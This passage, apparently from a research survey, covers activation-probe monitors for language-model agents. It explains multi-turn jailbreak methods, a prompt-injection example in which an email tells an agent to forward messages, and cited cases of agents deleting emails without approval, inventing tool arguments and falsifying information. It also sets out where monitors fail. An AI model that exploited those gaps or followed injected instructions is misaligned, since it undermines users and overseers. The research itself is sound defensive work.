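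On SHADE-Arena, the question was "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" Questions this general led to false alarms in BashArena's long episodes, perhaps because an agent that takes many steps nearly always does some small thing that nobody requested. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore asked about "actions towards a hidden side task" instead. An operator can only ask such a specific question after deciding which kind of misconduct to look for, so other kinds might go unnoticed.

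### Whether the monitor needs the original states

An operator can add the question in two ways. One is to put it directly after the live conversation, so that the model attends to the states it used when it acted. The other is to copy the conversation into a new prompt and have the model read it again, as Tillman and Mossing did. Rereading produces different states from the same words, and might lose information about why the model acted as it did.

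Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) measured the loss in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?* In their main task, a model judged whether the writer of an anecdote was in the wrong, after the user had hinted at an answer. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. In a second task, the hint was an instruction hidden in a tool's output.

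Their monitor was a set of small trainable changes to the model's weights that took effect only after the conversation ended. The researchers then asked the altered model a question, which it answered "Yes" or "No" with access to all the stored states from the conversation. As a check, they added or subtracted a random vector inside the model, a change that was not visible in the text. The monitor could learn to tell whether the vector had been added or subtracted.

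They trained separate monitors on the original states and on three substitutes. In the first, another model had lightly paraphrased the text. In the second, the exact text appeared inside a single user message. In the third, the conversation kept its format but began with a system prompt describing it as a replay. Every monitor had to predict what happened in the original run. These are the AUROC scores on the main task:

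| States available to the monitor | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrased text | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Same text in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same text after a system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original states performed best for every model, but across both tasks they beat the strongest substitute by at most 0.014. Anyone who can run the same model on the same text can therefore obtain most of the information these monitors use. Changing the wording lowers performance more than changing the format does.

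The original states help more than average in one group of cases. For some anecdotes, the paraphrase changed the answer the model gave without a hint, which suggests that its judgement depended on details of wording. All the methods did worse on these cases, but the monitors with the original states often had a larger lead. A simpler method, which used only how strongly the model had preferred its answer in the original run, scored between 0.92 and 0.96 overall but up to 0.275 lower on these cases than on the rest.

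So a second reading seems an acceptable substitute for many purposes, but a worse one when the model's behaviour is sensitive to small changes. In all these tests, the model chose between two single-token answers with its reasoning switched off. Oldfield and colleagues leave open whether their kind of monitor would work better on very long inputs than probes that combine many token scores.

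## Agents that act over many turns

Most of the monitors for long inputs evaluate a finished text. An agent keeps adding to its text and makes a new decision each time it acts, so the monitor needs a new choice of token positions at every turn.

Suppose a user writes, "Pay this month's invoice from the print shop, but ask me before you spend more than €500." The agent reasons that it needs to find the invoice and calls a tool to search the user's email. The tool returns an email with an invoice for €740 and no account number. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the email for AI agents to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. The agent then reasons again before taking its next action.

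At every turn, the software gives the model the whole record so far, followed by the template tokens that open the assistant's turn. Each turn therefore has its own final prompt position. These are some of the places where the agent could settle what to do:

| Position | What the agent might settle there |
| --- | --- |
| Last token of the user's message | Whether the task is acceptable, and which limit applies |
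| Final prompt position of the first turn | Whether to use a tool |
| End of the email | What the invoice costs, and whether the email contains an instruction |
| Final prompt position of the second turn | Whether to go on with the user's task or follow the email |
| End of the second piece of reasoning | Whether to ask, search again, pay or forward |
| First tokens of the second call | Which tool to use |
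| Tokens of the call's arguments | Which account number to enter |

Gong and colleagues computed a tool-call vector at a single position at the end of the prompt, and it had a weaker effect in long conversations than in short coding prompts. Several features of agent trajectories make any single position less reliable.

### Harm that builds up over several messages

An attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look fairly harmless. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied how well the states of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters separate such conversations from harmless ones. They used three automated attack methods. Crescendo escalates gradually, ActorAttack approaches the topic through a network of fictional characters, and X-Teaming plans a strategy in advance. The researchers read harmfulness at the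 last token of the user's message, the position that Zhao and colleagues had identified for single requests.

The model's states for harmful and harmless conversations became easier to separate as the conversations went on, most clearly for Crescendo and ActorAttack. Removing the conversation history generally reduced the separation, as one would expect if the last message seems harmless by itself, such as "Now give the exact amounts". Merging the conversation into a single user message also generally reduced it, so the boundaries between turns seem to matter as well as the words.

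A simpler explanation for part of the increase over time is that attackers state their aim more openly towards the end. The best-performing direction also came from final messages, so it should fit late messages better than early ones.

A monitor like Latent Guard could still work at the last token of a message, because that token can attend to the whole conversation. But it would probably need training examples from conversations. Directions computed from single requests were less consistent across layers, and directions from different attack methods had low to moderate cosine similarity. Each direction generally worked best on the attack method it came from.

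### What an action draws on

An agent has usually just written some reasoning when it acts, but the end of that reasoning may not be the best place to look for its decision. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, trained and tested models on simulated household tasks, science experiments and function calls. They found that when the models generated an action, nearly 80 percent of attention went to the prompt and the rest to the reasoning. "Prompt" here includes the history and the latest observation, so in the invoice example it would cover the email as well as the user's request.

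This figure is weak evidence about what causes the action. If the prompt is four times as long as the reasoning, attention spread evenly over all tokens would also put 80 percent on the prompt. Liu and colleagues argue that length can't be the full explanation, because more than half of the most-attended positions are in the prompt. But such a prompt would contain 80 percent of those positions by chance. If the actual share were only a little above half, reasoning tokens would be overrepresented among the most-attended positions.

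A token's contribution to a head's output depends not only on its attention weight but also on the vector the head computes from the token's state and multiplies by that weight. Suppose a head gives 80 percent of its attention to a prompt token whose vector has length 0.1, and 20 percent to a reasoning token whose vector has length 2. The prompt token contributes a vector of length 0.08 and the reasoning token one of length 0.4. This measurement also averages over all layers and heads, including heads that have no effect on the action.

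The researchers also measured how much of the training signal for action tokens reaches each part of the text. Prompt tokens received 73 to 85 percent of it, but this figure is also a total over all tokens, so it has the same problem with length.

Their behavioural tests are more informative. They compared actions the model chose after reasoning with actions it had to choose immediately. Both became more accurate in parallel during training, so reasoning still helped, but its advantage didn't grow. They then replaced the model's reasoning with randomly chosen reasoning that supported a different action. Versions from later in training were more likely to keep the action they would have chosen without reasoning, especially when the inserted reasoning was short. Some of this may be appropriate, since random reasoning often won't fit the task.

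How much an agent relies on its prompt versus its reasoning also depends on how developers train it. When Liu and colleagues left the action tokens out of the training objective for 30 percent of examples, the models no longer became more resistant to inserted reasoning. With reinforcement learning, this change raised Qwen3-4B's success on unfamiliar household tasks from 44 to 52 percent. Further training could therefore make a probe at the end of the reasoning more or less useful.

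### When the call contradicts the reasoning

In the invoice example, the agent might write that it needs to ask for the account number and then make one up. *StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of error in Qwen3-8B. The paper tests the model on pairs of situations that differ in one condition. When the model had everything it needed, it chose the right function 97 to 98 percent of the time. When the user had left out a required value, the model identified the gap in its reasoning in 95 percent of responses but asked the user for the value in only 65 percent.

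In one case, a user wanted to set up two-factor authentication and gave an ID but no phone number. In the last sentence of its reasoning, the model decided to ask for the number, but it then called the setup tool with "+1234567890".

A probe at the end of that reasoning might correctly detect a decision to ask and still fail to predict the call. The experiment doesn't show where the model stopped following the decision, but the start of the call is a likely place. Once the model has begun a call that requires a phone number, it has to write something in that field. Before the tool runs, a monitor could catch the error by comparing the finished call with the reasoning and the user's messages.

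Lu and colleagues trained the model with a reward for each token. A fixed copy of the original model scores every token under the actual situation and under its paired situation:

token reward = log p(token in the actual situation) − log p(token in the paired situation)

Each probability also depends on a description of the appropriate actions, and the researchers limit the reward to between −1 and 1. If a response contains a statement that a value is missing, followed by an assumption that it's available, the statement can get a positive reward and the assumption a negative one. Combining these rewards with rewards for completing tasks raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on BFCL's multi-turn tasks from 45.5 to 55.2 percent. But in a test with no tools available, the rate of hallucinated tool use fell only from 59.8 to 56.1 percent.

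### Understanding the situation and still choosing badly

An agent may also know that the invoice is for €740 and that the limit is €500, and pay anyway. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) looked for this pattern in 17 fast systems that choose from a list of possible actions without writing any reasoning, and in a reasoning model, GPT-6.1. For each of 19,663 situations, the researchers asked for the next action and, separately, for facts such as whether the last action had succeeded. In the six most accurate systems, 73 to 85 percent of the wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly.

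Of GPT-6.1's wrong actions, 85.2 percent followed correct answers to every factual question. That share is less surprising than it sounds, because these systems rarely get the facts wrong. GPT-6.1 answered every factual question correctly in 94.3 percent of situations, so if its factual errors were unrelated to its wrong actions, about 94 percent of the wrong actions would follow correct answers. Misreading does matter, since GPT-6.1 chose wrongly in 29.9 percent of situations when it had at least one fact wrong, compared with 10.5 percent when it had them all right.

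A more controlled test used generated situations in which the facts fully determine the right action. Some systems answered every factual question correctly and always chose the right action when given only the facts. Their accuracy at choosing fell by 20 to 45 percentage points when they had to find the facts in the full record and choose. Giving them their own factual answers recovered 15 to 28 points, so combining the facts into a choice caused much of the problem in these cases.

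In the benchmark's ordinary situations, supplying the correct facts improved most systems by at most 7 points. Stating the next sub-goal improved one system by 16 points on household tasks. A monitor that checks whether an agent has understood its situation would therefore miss many bad actions. But Li and colleagues asked the factual questions in isolation, so their results don't show that a system represented those facts while choosing an action.

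### Competing text in a long record

Long trajectories also contain outdated and repeated information. If the print shop sends a corrected invoice, the record will contain two amounts. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, separated the effect of such competing information from the effect of length. Five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters had to find a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text around the statement. When statements in the same format replaced the neutral text, such as codes for other things or different codes for the river, accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21.

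Liu's proposed explanation resembles the dilution of a softmax-weighted monitor. Thousands of irrelevant tokens with very low attention scores take little weight away from the right statement, but a few close competitors can take a lot. Across 126,473 trials, the measured attention to the right statement explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in the models' losses, depending on the model, while length explained 2 to 8 percent.

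Nearly all of the damage came from statements that gave a different code for the same thing. At 32,000 tokens, the text contained about 50 rival codes on average. When a text gives several codes for the river and nothing marks one as correct, even a perfect reader has to guess, so some of the loss comes from unanswerable questions rather than failed retrieval. An agent usually has more information for choosing between conflicting statements, such as the order in which two invoices arrived. Liu also didn't intervene on attention, so the results show that attention predicts the loss, but not that it causes it.

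Liu also found that Qwen2.5-1.5B coped well with 32,000 tokens of neutral text, but hiding that text from attention while keeping its positions in the sequence cut accuracy by 46 points. Experiments that locate a computation by blocking attention to long stretches of a trajectory could therefore disrupt a model even if it doesn't need the information there.

### When earlier tokens disappear

A long trajectory can exceed the amount of text that the model can process. Many agents then summarize the earlier text, discard it and continue from the summary, which is called context compaction. In the invoice example, the summary might be "The user wants the print shop's invoice paid." This summary omits the spending limit, and the positions where a monitor could have read the limit were discarded with the earlier text.

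*Governance Decay* (2026) measured how compaction affected seven models that had to follow a rule while completing a task. None broke the rule with the full text available, but after one compaction they broke it in 30 percent of runs. A further test on a GLM model showed that the cause was the rule's absence from the summary. The model broke the rule 60 percent of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when the rule was put back into the same summary.

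Restating a rule doesn't always work this well. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent cleaning up an inbox needed approval before deleting emails. It made no unauthorised deletions in 100 sessions before compaction, but made some in 30 of 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the rule was missing from the summary. When the user restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still made unauthorised deletions in 13 of 100 sessions.

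Ordinary performance tests can miss the problem. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two were missing after the tenth, while task scores barely changed. In real sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

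If the summary produced by compaction omits a limit, a probe on the agent's later states can't recover it, and those states may look normal. An operator could reduce this risk by storing the user's original rules and the monitor's earlier scores outside the model.

Compression can also happen inside the model. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for models that combine attention with recurrent layers. The early layers process every token. The method then selects tokens in tool results whose content the recurrent layers' running summary already covers, and replaces each group of similar states with its average, so the later layers process fewer positions.

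A linear probe's score on an averaged state is the average of its scores on the individual states. Merging can therefore hide one suspicious token among harmless ones, even from a monitor that uses the highest score. The method leaves outliers unmerged, which may preserve the score of a very unusual token, but it wasn't designed for monitoring.

The compression method from He and colleagues keeps recognised exact values, such as identifiers, and the tokens at the action boundary, where the model begins its next turn. A monitor can therefore still read the boundary, although a probe trained without compression might need recalibration.

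### Comparing states before and after outside text

The attacker's line in the email is an example of prompt injection. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, developed a way to detect it by comparing two states:

drift vector = state after the user's task and the outside text − state after the user's task alone

Both states come from the last token of the input, before the model generates anything. In the invoice example, one would come from the user's request alone and the other from the request followed by the email. In most experiments, the input ended with a fixed sentence asking the model to list the requests it was about to carry out. In a test on one model, the method worked about as well without that sentence.

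The researchers trained a linear classifier to distinguish the drift vectors of clean texts from those of texts with an added instruction. The training set used only harmless instructions, while the test set also included malicious requests and jailbreaks. At the best layer, the classifier's AUROC was at least 0.99 in all six models, which ranged from 3.8 to 70 billion parameters.

In one test on Phi-3 3.8B, the classifier distinguished between two kinds of text that contained the same questions, only one of which addressed them to the model as instructions. Its AUROC was close to chance at layer 7 (0.577) and 0.989 at layer 15. In Mixtral, a learned measure of the distance between the two states grew as the model read more of an injected instruction. This supports taking the reading at the end of the text, and might also help an operator find where the injection begins.

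The distances were similar whether or not the model obeyed the injected instruction, so the method mainly detects that a new instruction has arrived, and the term "drift" may suggest more than that. Abdelnabi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the signal reflects the instruction's meaning or structural features of the text. Long injected passages produced smaller distances in some models, which an attacker might be able to exploit.

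These experiments used a single request followed by outside text. With an agent, the operator also has to choose which earlier state to use as the baseline. Comparing with the original request could make ordinary progress look like drift, while comparing only with the previous turn could miss a gradual change.

### Reading at every action boundary

A simpler approach for agents is to read one hidden state just before each turn. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on hidden states at the template tokens that open the assistant's turn, to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injected instruction. They tested eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The probe at the best layer of each model had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979 on attacks, system instructions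 and task types that were all absent from the training data.

They also compared positions within a turn in two models. These are the AUROC scores at the best layer for each position:

| Position | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four tokens around the start of the assistant's turn | 0.973 to 0.980 | 0.925 to 0.944 |
| End of the reasoning | 0.935 | 0.837 |
| End of the tool call | 0.794 | 0.712 |

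The start of the turn comes right after the tool result, while the state at the end of the call may mostly reflect the call itself. The comparison between these positions might turn out differently for a probe that predicts whether the agent will obey the injection. The labels cover only the latest tool result, so a turn can count as negative even if the agent is still acting on an instruction it read two turns earlier.

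On trajectories written by other models, a probe on Qwen3-8B did about as well as probes on those models themselves. This makes it possible to monitor an agent whose internal states aren't accessible, but it also suggests the signal comes largely from the text and isn't specific to the acting model's decision.

Detecting an injection also doesn't stop the agent from following it. Among 634 turns where the probe had detected an injection, the model's reasoning recognised the risk in 47 percent without preventing an unsafe action. In another 31 percent, the reasoning didn't mention the risk. Dong and colleagues therefore used the probe to decide when to start the model's reasoning with a short warning, and kept the warning in place for the next three turns. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks and of ordinary tasks completed:

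| Defence | Qwen3-8B, attacks | Qwen3-8B, tasks | Qwen3.5-27B, attacks | Qwen3.5-27B, tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.2 | 65.6 | 34.6 | 92.4 |
| Warning at every turn | 3.6 | 54.3 | 0.0 | 82.4 |
| Warning when the probe detects an injection | 2.9 | 69.1 | 0.0 | 89.7 |

The probe's main benefit is preventing the loss of ordinary performance that comes from warning the model at every turn. Even with the warning, some tool calls contradicted the reasoning. In one case, a model restated the user's request for a restaurant in its reasoning and picked one, but its next tool call sent the email the attacker wanted.

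It is uncertain how well probes work on new kinds of error. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), probes on middle layers detected types of tool-calling error absent from their training data. But Bhandari (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on ordinary tool use in Qwen2.5-14B and found that simple measures of the model's uncertainty worked better than the probes when an attack tried to override the system instructions. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that a nearly perfect score at separating clean from attacked inputs can reflect incidental differences between them.

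Readings at successive boundaries can also help predict whether an agent will fail. *Goal-Drift Probes* reports an AUROC of 0.989 for predicting failure three steps ahead in a Qwen2.5-7B agent on household tasks. The best turn for predicting failure varies. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), one agent's probe reached 0.86 after the first round, while another's rose from 0.591 to 0.896 between the first and third rounds. Probes may succeed partly by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore tests whether a probe can separate successful from failed runs of the same task, and compares it with a baseline that uses only the length of the record.

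Reading every turn also gives a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 2 percent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 percent of the trajectories that contained falsification. If false alarms were independent across turns, a harmless trajectory of 30 turns would have about a 45 percent chance of at least one. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of neutral turns, that chance would be about 26 percent, but the probe caught only 18.9 percent of the trajectories with falsification.
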